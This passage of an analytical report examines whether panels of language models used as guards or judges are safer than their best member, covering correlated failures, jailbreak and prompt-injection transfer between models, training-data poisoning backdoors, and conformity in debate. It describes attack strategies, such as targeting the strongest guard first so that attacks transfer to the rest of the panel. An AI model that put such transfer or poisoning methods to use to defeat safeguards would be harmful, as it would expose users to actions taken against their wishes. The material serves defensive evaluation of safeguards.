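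The average gain was much smaller than in that example. On the medical questions, the best five-model panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. On general knowledge, the corresponding error rates for six-model panels were 14.1% and 14.9%. In a typical medical run, the method first chose two models from the same developer, OpenAI, because both were strong, and then added Qwen, Kimi and Gemini models for variety. A rival rule that used only the first two terms chose GPT-4.1-nano, a small model with 66.8% accuracy, as the third member, and the panel's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

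The method also needs more labelled cases as the panel grows. It looks up which verdict was usually right for each pattern of answers, rather than taking a majority vote. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of true and false, and the general-knowledge test had only 8,000 statements to learn from. Many patterns never appeared, and the error rate with all thirteen models rose to 17.1%, three percentage points higher than with the best six.

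## Whether one attack works on every member

A test on random cases estimates how often all the members of an ensemble fail together in ordinary use. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and one who can keep trying needs to find only one input that defeats every member, which they can then reuse.

Suppose three independent guards each miss 10% of harmful requests, so that all three miss 0.1%. If each attempt has that chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

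$$1-(1-0.001)^N,$$

which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Against a single guard, 29 attempts would give the attacker the same 95%. Independence therefore makes the attacker do about a hundred times as much work, but it doesn't make the system safe from someone patient. Even that advantage disappears if an attack that works on one guard also works on the other two.

Attackers use both jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. An attack transfers when it was developed on one model and succeeds against another.

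### The prompt-injection competitions

Much of the recent evidence comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

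Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were not reliably more robust.

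The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to turn off their filters, so the rates are for models without the safeguards a company might add.

One participant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks together worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models from several families. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the attacks exploit something the models have in common, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. But the wording varied slightly from attack to attack, so the result doesn't show that any single text defeated all nine models. An attacker would need such a text against a panel whose members all read the same input.

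### Attacks on strong models transfer to weak ones

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally defeated.

| Attacks that had defeated | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
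| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An operator can use the top row to estimate the benefit of adding a second model to Claude Opus 4.5. If either model can stop a harmful action, the second would stop between 19% and 56% of the attacks that defeat Opus, depending on which model it is. This gain is much smaller than it would be if the models failed independently. In the competition, no model failed on more than 8.5% of all attempts, but each of the others failed on at least 44% of the attacks that had defeated Opus. Those attacks resemble the hard cases in the earlier examples, because an attack that defeats the most robust model tends to defeat the others too.

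An attacker who knows the members of such a panel would therefore do best to start with the strongest, whereas an attacker facing a router tries to reach the weakest.

The table covers only pairs of models, so, as with error correlations, it doesn't show how often one attack would defeat a larger panel. If an attack that defeats one member has a 60% chance of defeating each of two others, its chance of defeating both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. However, at most about 67 of the 2,679 attacks can have defeated every model, because Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only 2.5% of them.

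Attacks transferred in a similar direction in an earlier Gray Swan competition, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones, and that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses. It warns of correlated failures across different AI systems. With one attack from a curated set, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten attacks most models did so in nearly all of them.

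*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes the same one-way pattern in the 2026 results. Attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

Overall transfer rates vary with the attacks and the models. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the rate at 15% to 50% for attacks from the Gray Swan competitions. *SoK* (2026) reports an average of about 43% for the most transferable jailbreak method it compared. In *JailBound* (2026), on average 20.8% of the attacks developed on an open Qwen model worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though filters around the commercial service may have blocked some of the others.

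Some attacks don't transfer at all. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 that defeated the open Qwen model but worked on none of the closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They chose to publish these attacks because none transferred, so the number doesn't show how common such attacks are. The bottom row of the table is better evidence that the Claude models would stop nearly all the attacks that worked on Qwen.

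The competition's design may have inflated the transfer rates. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so an attack that eventually defeated Claude Opus 4.5 may have begun as an attack on a different model. But the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and an attack often failed the second time even against the model it had originally defeated. An attacker who could repeat the same attack would therefore probably succeed against more of an ensemble's members.

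### What makes an attack transfer

Models that represent text in similar ways tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 prompts, each pairing one of 33 known jailbreaks with one of 313 harmful requests. They collected ten answers to each prompt and had another model score how harmful and helpful each answer was.

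To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its internal activity. They then compared two models' lists of neighbours:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbours on both models' lists}}{\text{neighbours on either model's list}}.$$

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Few pairs scored above 0.5.

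The researchers tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another, using 380 pairs of models and counting each direction of transfer separately. The prediction was never poor for two very similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so a designer could use the similarity measure to reject a pair of ensemble members but not to approve one. Similarity was more closely related to how well the prediction worked among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

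Angell and colleagues then made models more similar through distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the one it had imitated. This is evidence that similarity helps cause jailbreaks to transfer. Two guards distilled from the same teacher may therefore acquire the same weaknesses, even if all the training examples were harmless.

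Similar behaviour doesn't require identical internal workings, which is why some kinds of attack don't transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input, such as its text, from attacks that change the numbers inside the model as it processes that input. They illustrate the difference with a simple model whose output is

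$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents input $x$ inside the model, and $w$ is a list of weights that turns those numbers into an output. A second model can compute exactly the same outputs with its internal numbers rotated by a matrix $Q$, as long as its weights are rotated to match.

A change to the input affects both models equally, because they compute the same function. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the first model's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If the rotation is random and each representation has $H$ numbers, the best attack on the first model has an average effect on the second of only about

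$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times its original size. With 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%, and the change is as likely to help the second model as to harm it.

The experiments fit the theory, even though real models differ by more than a rotation. Internal attacks on one language model rarely worked on unrelated models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions that Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned from one Llama model. Text jailbreaks could transfer between separate models that handle both text and images, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

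Most people who attack a commercial service can change only its inputs, so differences in internal workings between models protect mainly against attacks they couldn't carry out anyway. Images may be an exception, because two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that handle both text and images. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the component that translates an image for the language model, which differs so much between models that altering the image has much the same effect as altering the internal numbers.

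Chance events in training also affect how much two models' jailbreaks overlap. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 small models. They tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts and called a jailbreak reliable if at least 90% of the model's responses to it were not refusals.

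| What two models share | Correlation between their vulnerabilities | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same data, different run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Different data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the difference came from using a separate pretraining run, and changing the data as well added little. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that reward models from different pretraining runs overrate different outputs. A second vendor's model comes from a separate run, so the jailbreaks that work on it will probably differ somewhat, even if the vendors train on much the same text.

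These differences had less effect on the strongest jailbreaks. The 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model worked 92% as often on a model trained on different data. The models in the experiment had at most a billion parameters and all received the same safety training, so larger models from different companies may share fewer jailbreaks.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons shared web data could plant the same flaw in several models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant such a flaw. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

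The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. If the number needed stays constant, one batch of documents could be enough to backdoor both a small company's model and a much larger one.

No one has yet proven that one poisoned public source could reach several vendors. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, while a real poisoned page would also have to survive each company's filtering. They tested another backdoor that made a model switch languages, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

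The evidence is more direct for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned datasets meant to give a model a favourable attitude towards a subject such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The datasets worked for nearly all combinations of subject and model, and the models included GPT-4.1, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, which come from three developers. By contrast, the traits passed through number sequences in subliminal learning mostly transferred only between models that shared a base model.

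*PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found none immune to poisoning. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data, produced the planted behaviour 38.8% of the time on average. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on standard ability tests, so a company that relied on those tests would not notice the poisoning. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and two vendors that use the same contractor could receive the same poisoned examples.

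A shared source can make it much more likely that every model in an ensemble has the same backdoor. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker has poisoned a source used by three vendors, and that each vendor's model would then have an independent 50% chance of learning the backdoor. Each model has a 0.5% overall risk. If these risks were independent, all three models would be compromised in about one in eight million cases. Because the models share a source, the probability is 1% × 0.5³, or one in 800. Consensus sampling would not protect against the backdoor in those cases, because it depends on having enough safe members.

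The backdoor would also have to work in the member's role. A phrase that makes a chat model answer harmful requests might not make a guard label them safe. If the phrase makes the guard produce gibberish instead of a usable verdict, the harmful request gets through only if the decision rule treats a missing verdict as approval.

### Attacks on the whole system

An attacker may be able to attack the combined system directly, without relying on transfer. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this on three combinations of weak defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. The designers of two of the combinations had chosen parts to offset one another's weaknesses, and had tested the combinations against attackers who didn't know about the defences.

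Warren He and colleagues tested three combinations of defences, and attackers who knew about the defences defeated all three. One combination joined three separately designed detectors, but defeating it required barely more image distortion than defeating the strongest detector alone. The researchers suggest that this was partly because attacks transferred between the defences.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem with their seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. They first attacked each safeguard separately and counted the harmful requests for which every attack succeeded. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, this count predicted a 47% success rate for attacks on the combined system. When they attacked the six together, the rate was 57%.

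Chance in the search for attacks probably explains much of this gap. Two separate searches against the same model, with no safeguards, each succeeded on about 74% of requests. The correlation between their results was 0.62, which implies that both succeeded on about 67%. Counting only the requests where both succeeded would therefore show a drop of seven percentage points, which could be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard.

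The choice of attack can also change which safeguards seem strong. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the main search method, but 19% from another method that had a thirtieth of the search budget. A filter that flags improbable text blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. A measurement of how often two members fail together may therefore be valid only for the attacks tested.

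Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, none of which included the guard model. Every pair let through at least as many attacks as its stronger member did alone.

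## Whether a mixed panel is safer than its best member

An operator deciding whether to build a panel should compare it with its best member at the same cost. If two safeguards together let through as many attacks as the stronger one alone, the operator has paid for the second and gained nothing. Some of the evidence for panels shows only that they beat their average member, which is much easier.

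### Why the average member is the wrong comparison

Suppose two of three judges are each right 90% of the time and always agree, while the third is right 60% of the time. The two always outvote the third, so the majority vote is also right 90% of the time. The panel appears to add ten percentage points to the members' average of 80%, but it is no more accurate than either of the two better judges alone.

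Kohli points out that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge. Kohli's own nine-model panel scored 72.0% on the sentence-pair test, against 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. On a third test, with two possible answers, the panel scored 88.7% and its best member 91.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

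A little arithmetic explains how a vote can do worse than one of the voters. Call the best of three guards $A$ and the others $B$ and $C$. When the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", a majority vote changes $A$'s decision only if $B$ and $C$ both disagree with it. The panel's error rate is therefore

$$P(A\text{ wrong}) - P(A\text{ wrong, } B\text{ and }C\text{ right}) + P(A\text{ right, } B\text{ and }C\text{ wrong}).$$

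If $A$ is wrong on 10% of cases, $B$ and $C$ on 20% each, and their errors are independent, a majority vote corrects $A$ on 6.4% of cases and wrongly overrules it on 3.6%, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.2%. If $A$ is wrong on only 5% of cases, the vote corrects it on 3.2% and wrongly overrules it on 3.8%, so the panel does slightly worse than $A$ alone. Shared faults make the panel less accurate, because $B$ and $C$ are then less often right when $A$ is wrong.

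Most real panels seem to do worse than their best member unless someone chooses members of similar strength. In the 67-model study, Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one.

### Equal cost and equal false refusals

Running three models costs roughly three times as much as running one of the same size, and the operator could instead spend that money on a larger model or on more attempts by the best one. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the pooled predictions of two models with about 300 million parameters each beat those of a 750-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. But a 600-million-parameter model trained on more text, at about the same total training cost as the pair, matched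 the pair to within the margin of error. The test measured text prediction, not safety, but a panel's lead over a larger model can disappear in the same way. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) similarly reports that two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work did worse than using the same number of tokens to draw more answers from the model.

A panel of guards should also be compared with a single guard that refuses just as many harmless requests. If any member can block, the panel never misses more harmful requests than its best member does, so a comparison of misses alone can't favor the single guard. But many guards produce a score, and an operator can make one of these stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks. In Ullah and Serwadda's test of juries on database queries, the best pairs and trios of judges separated good queries from bad ones only slightly better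 than the best single judge did.

*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) found a small gain from combining models to detect harmful text. A small classifier was trained on the internal activity of each of four Qwen and Llama models, and the classifiers' outputs were then combined. The best combination reached an F1 score of 87.7%, against 86.7% for the best single classifier. F1 is high only when a detector both catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. Combinations of Qwen and Llama tended to beat pairs from one family. The 87.7% is the best result from eleven combinations, so part of the one-point gain may be luck. Combining models also about doubled the computation needed to run the detector.

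### A radiology test that separates dangerous errors from harmless ones

Even a panel that makes fewer errors than its best member may not be safer, because some errors do far more harm than others. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and safety separately in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Before any model answered them, a radiologist marked every option that could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. Choosing a marked option counted as a high-risk error.

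One question describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel beside it, and the correct answer is scimitar syndrome. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because they would lead to the wrong operation or an unnecessary urgent assessment. The third names an overlapping condition that would not change her treatment, but an ordinary exam would mark all three as equally wrong.

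The researchers tested 34 models with downloadable weights, and fixed four panels of three before the analysis:

- Dense Mid: Qwen-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2, which are similar in size;
- Frontier: Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1;
- Qwen scale: the 4-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3;
- Cross scale: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-3-32B and Mistral-Large-3, which differ in both family and size.

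Each panel answered by majority vote under three conditions. In the first, the models received only the question. In the second, they also received a short explanation supporting the right answer, with one distracting sentence added. In the third, they received passages that a search retrieved from a radiology reference site. The table gives percentages of the 200 questions, with the lowest high-risk error rate of any panel member in brackets.

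| Panel | Question only: high-risk | Question only: synchronized | Explanation: high-risk | Explanation: synchronized | Search: high-risk | Search: synchronized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Mid | 4.5 (5.0) | 4.5 | 2.0 (1.5) | 2.0 | 5.5 (5.5) | 5.5 |
| Frontier | 7.5 (5.5) | 7.0 | 3.0 (1.0) | 2.0 | 5.0 (5.0) | 9.0 |
| Qwen scale | 8.0 (8.0) | 7.5 | 2.5 (1.5) | 1.5 | 6.5 (5.5) | 5.5 |
| Cross scale | 9.5 (7.5) | 4.5 | 3.0 (1.5) | 2.5 | 5.0 (5.0) | 6.0 |

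When given only the question, all 34 models averaged 12.0% high-risk errors, and the four panels averaged 7.4%. The panels' own members averaged 8.5%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from leaving out weak models, some with as few as half a billion parameters, and the rest came from voting.

A panel made fewer high-risk errors than its best member in only one of the twelve cases, the same number in four and more in seven. The average difference was 0.8 percentage points, or between one and two questions out of 200. Differences this small are weak evidence in any single case, and the twelve cases are not independent because they share questions and members. The comparison also puts the panels at a disadvantage, because the best member was chosen after the results were known and separately for each measure. Compared with its most accurate member instead, a panel made fewer high-risk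 errors in four cases, more in four and the same number in four.

The Cross scale panel shows that a more accurate system can be less safe. With the explanation, the panel got 10 questions wrong and Qwen-3-32B alone got 12 wrong, but six of the panel's errors were high-risk, compared with three of Qwen's. Voting removes mistakes that only one member makes and keeps those that two or more share, and in this test many models often chose the same dangerous option. When given only the question, the 34 models made about 46% of all their high-risk errors on just 15 of the 200 questions. On one of those 15, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option.

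### When the radiology panels were unanimously wrong

In a synchronized failure, all three models give the same wrong answer, so a doctor would have no warning. These failures averaged 5.9% of questions when the models saw only the question, 2.0% with the explanation and 6.5% with search results. When the Frontier panel received search results, its total errors fell from 29 to 26, but its synchronized failures rose from 14 to 18. All three members read the same passages, which may have led them to the same mistake. Similarly, a shared corrupted input made all eight of Zinner's models fail together more often.

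Given only the question, the Cross scale panel made 19 high-risk errors and had 9 synchronized failures, so its members disagreed on at least 10 of the high-risk errors. A system that referred split votes to a radiologist could have caught those, but the panels in the experiment couldn't refer cases. When all three members chose different answers, the panel did what no hospital would do and took the answer that came first alphabetically.

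Comparing the Qwen scale panel with Dense Mid doesn't cleanly test whether mixing families helps. Qwen scale had more synchronized failures when given only the question, but its members were also weaker. Its smallest model was right 69% of the time, while Dense Mid's least accurate member was right 80% of the time. The Cross scale panel is a closer match for Qwen scale, since both scored 80% on the question alone. In that condition, Cross scale had fewer synchronized failures (9 against 15) but more high-risk errors (19 against 16). With search results, it had slightly more synchronized failures and fewer high-risk errors. A fair test of mixing families would match the members of the two panels one by one on accuracy.

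The rates also depend on who labels the options. A second radiologist labelled all 865 options without seeing the first one's labels, and the two agreed on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8% of the time. The second marked 69% of options as high-risk, and the first marked 33%. The second also marked most of the options that the first considered high-risk, so the errors in the table are probably dangerous, but stricter labelling could change which panels beat their members.

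Wind and colleagues found a much larger effect from changing what the models read. Giving them a correct explanation without the distracting sentence cut the average high-risk error rate from 12.0% to 2.6%. A clinician wrote each explanation knowing the answer, so this is an upper limit on what better evidence could do. Still, the result suggests that a hospital with money for one improvement should look at the sources its model reads before adding a second and third model.

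### HeteroGuard: weak judges that vote on harm

Unlike the radiology panels, which answered questions, a guard panel judges answers from other models. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested such panels in *HeteroGuard*, using three small models as judges, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge read a question and its answer, then replied 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. The system flagged the answer if at least two judges replied 1. The researchers tested all 20 possible trios from a pool of six models from different families, running each trio on answers that five other models had given to 5,000 prompts.

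For comparison, three runs of Llama-3.1-8B voted on the same answers. Each cell below shows the median of the 20 mixed trios, followed by the result for the three Llama runs.

| Model under test | Flags that were correct | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 52.5% / 43.6% | 43.6% / 49.6% | 3.5% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% / 23.6% | 41.4% / 51.4% | 4.7% / 6.4% |
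| phi-4 | 8.6% / 8.9% | 21.6% / 30.6% | 2.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% / 32.8% | 49.5% / 37.9% | 10.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% / 34.0% | 68.2% / 36.6% | 12.9% / 4.8% |

On the two GLM models, the mixed trios raised fewer false alarms and a larger share of their flags were correct, but they caught less harm. On the two Qwen models, they caught more harm but raised more than twice as many false alarms. Neither pattern shows that mixed judges are better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, since any single judge could make the same trade-off by becoming stricter or more lenient. The mixed trios had higher F1 scores on two of the five models, and on one of those the difference was only 0.2 points.

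Many of the harmful answers fell inside the boundary, where the system treats answers as safe. For four of the five models, the typical trio missed more than half of the harmful answers, including 78% of phi-4's. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it missed about a third. The system also counted any garbled verdict as "safe", which may have added to the misses.

In one case the mixture clearly helped. When asked for a story in which a girl humiliates a boy, phi-4 wrote one that the reference judge considered harmful. All three runs of the Llama judge passed it. In a mixed trio, the Llama judge passed the story again, but the Qwen and Gemma judges outvoted Llama.

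The study does not show whether diversity or ability made the difference, because the researchers ran copies of only one of the six judges and did not compare the trios with the best judge working alone. A much larger Qwen model supplied the reference labels. Another model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled answers, but the two together called only nine of those answers harmful, so the check is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are on harmful cases.

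Chen and colleagues present HeteroGuard as a way to sort answers by risk, and say that it does not replace a complete guardrail. The number of votes helps with this sorting because the share of answers that were actually harmful rose steadily from zero votes to three. An operator could log answers with one vote, send those with two to a stronger, more expensive model, and block those with three. The expensive model would then run less often, but it would never check the harmful answers that drew no votes.

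### Mixing against repeated sampling from one model

An operator with enough computing power for six model runs could run six different models once each or the best one six times. Researchers have studied this choice mostly with a method called Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models each write an answer and another model, the aggregator, combines the answers into a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the method, reported that several different models consistently gave better results than one.

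Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same six models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's own. The mixture of six won 59.1% of comparisons, beating its best member, WizardLM, which won 53.1% by itself. But six answers from WizardLM, combined by the same aggregator, won 65.7%. Most of the apparent benefit of variety came from combining several attempts.

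The mixture did worse because its other five members were weaker, scoring between 25.4% and 43.9%. To separate the effects of accuracy and variety, Li and colleagues built more than 70 combinations from three small specialised models, and measured how accurate the proposed answers were on average and how much they varied. Both helped, but accuracy mattered more on all three tests. On a test of reasoning about code, raising accuracy by one standard deviation added 4.5 points, while raising variety by one standard deviation added 1.4.

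Mixing did win narrowly when no model was best at everything. The researchers pooled questions on general knowledge, code and mathematics, and each of the three models was best at a different subject. Two of the 13 mixtures beat repeated attempts by the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. An operator who knew each question's subject could have done better still by running the best model for that subject six times.

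Chen's later work supports mixing when the members are equally good. Chen used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and compared answers from three different models with three attempts by the best single one. The mixed answers scored 2.7 points higher on average and were better in all 60 splits of the data. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated attempts by one model and 0.42 between different models, so the different models could correct more of each other's mistakes. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain shrank to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

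None of these tests counted dangerous errors. Wind and colleagues counted them when sampling each of eight models up to 20 times, and found that repeated sampling barely helped. High-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1% when the models saw only the question, and from 7.4% to 6.9% when they were given search results. Sampling one model repeatedly, as an alternative to a panel, may therefore improve safety no more than a panel does.

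### When nobody knows which member is best

All these comparisons assume that the operator can identify the best member, which is often hard. In the earlier example, three independent guards are wrong on 5%, 20% and 20% of cases. An operator who picks one at random gets an average error rate of 15%. The panel's error rate is 5.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points higher than the best guard's but 9.4 points lower than the average for a random pick.

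A short test would usually settle that choice. On 200 labelled cases, the good guard would make about 10 errors and each of the others about 40. If the guards were instead wrong on 10% and 11% of cases, we couldn't reliably tell from 200 cases which was better, but picking the worse one would raise the error rate by only one percentage point. A shortage of test cases is therefore a weak reason to build a panel. A better reason is that the system may face cases unlike those in the test, because attackers invent new methods and users ask about new things.

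Rankings can change a great deal when that happens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models. The guard with the highest overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on publicly available prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, while a different guard held up best. Kohli's best judge on the first set of sentence pairs was not the best on the second. Ron and colleagues' flawless AI-written programs would have made a better triple than a random mixture, but 200 random tests could not identify which programs were flawless.

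A panel tuned on old cases can match or beat its best member on new ones. *Best-of-∞* (2025) used the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, to set how much weight each model's answers received, then applied those weights to the 2025 edition. Of 165 groups of three models, 106 did at least as well on the new problems as their strongest member, which was known only afterwards. The other 59 did worse.

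The radiology results allow a similar check. Suppose an operator had chosen the member of each panel that made the fewest high-risk errors when given only the question, and kept it after the system began to supply explanations or search results. In the eight later cases, the panel would have made fewer high-risk errors than that member in four, more in three and the same number in one. The panel therefore did about as well as a member chosen in advance, though it did worse than one chosen with hindsight and needed three times as many model runs.

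An operator who wants protection against choosing the wrong model should first discard those that are clearly worse, and mix only those that testing can't rank. Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from one small Qwen model, then added answers from a second model. The score rose by around 2 points when the second model was about as accurate as Qwen, and fell by more than 1.5 points when it was 5 points less accurate.

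## What happens when the members see each other's answers

In most of the panels described so far, each member answers without seeing the others' answers. Designers often let members read one another's work so that they can correct mistakes, but a member with the right answer may then abandon it because the others disagree.

In the earlier example, three independent guards that each miss 10% of harmful requests together miss 0.1% if any of them can block, and 2.8% under majority vote. Suppose any guard can block, but the guards discuss each request first, and a guard that disagrees with the other two always gives in. The system then decides by majority vote in effect, and it misses 28 times as many harmful requests. If the system already used majority vote, the discussion would change none of its decisions, so an accuracy test would not detect the conformity. But every wrong decision would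 be unanimous, so the operator could no longer use split votes as a warning.

### Debate

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the system takes a majority vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested two-round debates among groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered common sense (CommonSenseQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), with 100 questions from each test and five repetitions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

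| | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| One of each model, before debate | 66.6 | 57.8 | 86.8 |
| One of each model, after debate | 65.4 | 63.4 | 90.2 |
| Two Llamas and a Mistral, before debate | 58.2 | 51.8 | 82.6 |
| Two Llamas and a Mistral, after debate | 50.2 | 43.6 | 75.8 |

Seven mixed groups were scored on three tests, and debate lowered the score in 15 of the 21 cases, including all seven on CommonSenseQA, though some of the drops were within the margin of error. The group with one of each model improved on the other two tests but still did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

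Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other member agreed with it, which is when a mixed ensemble needs that member to keep its answer. Telling the models that they would score points only for correct answers did not help.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much debate reduces the independence of models' answers. They used three copies of one model at a time, and compared each debate with a control in which the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing the others'. The questions included factual questions, moral judgements and harmful requests. After three rounds, debate had raised accuracy over the initial vote by at most about one percentage point. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points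 more common than in the control.

In longer debates, the researchers calculated the number of effective votes, as Kohli did for nine judges. On questions where the copies disagreed at first, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without contact. When a group started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, much like the guards in the example above.

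A model's stated reasons for changing its answer may not show whether a good argument persuaded it. Batra and colleagues made models that were about to change their answers respond immediately after reading the other responses, before writing any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control. The gap was similar for Gemma and smaller for Llama.

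Mixing model families does not seem to prevent conformity. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, built teams of ten agents, five from each of two small models, and gave them difficult MMLU questions. The table shows how often all ten were wrong.

| Team | At the start | After debate | After revising separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | 25.3% | 35.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | 26.5% | 34.5% | 15.0% |

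During debate, members therefore gave up right answers that some of them had already found, while members who revised separately found new ones. In a guard panel where any member can block, losing right answers this way would directly raise the miss rate. These figures come from a single run of 100 questions. On difficult arithmetic, however, debate lowered the all-wrong rate for both teams.

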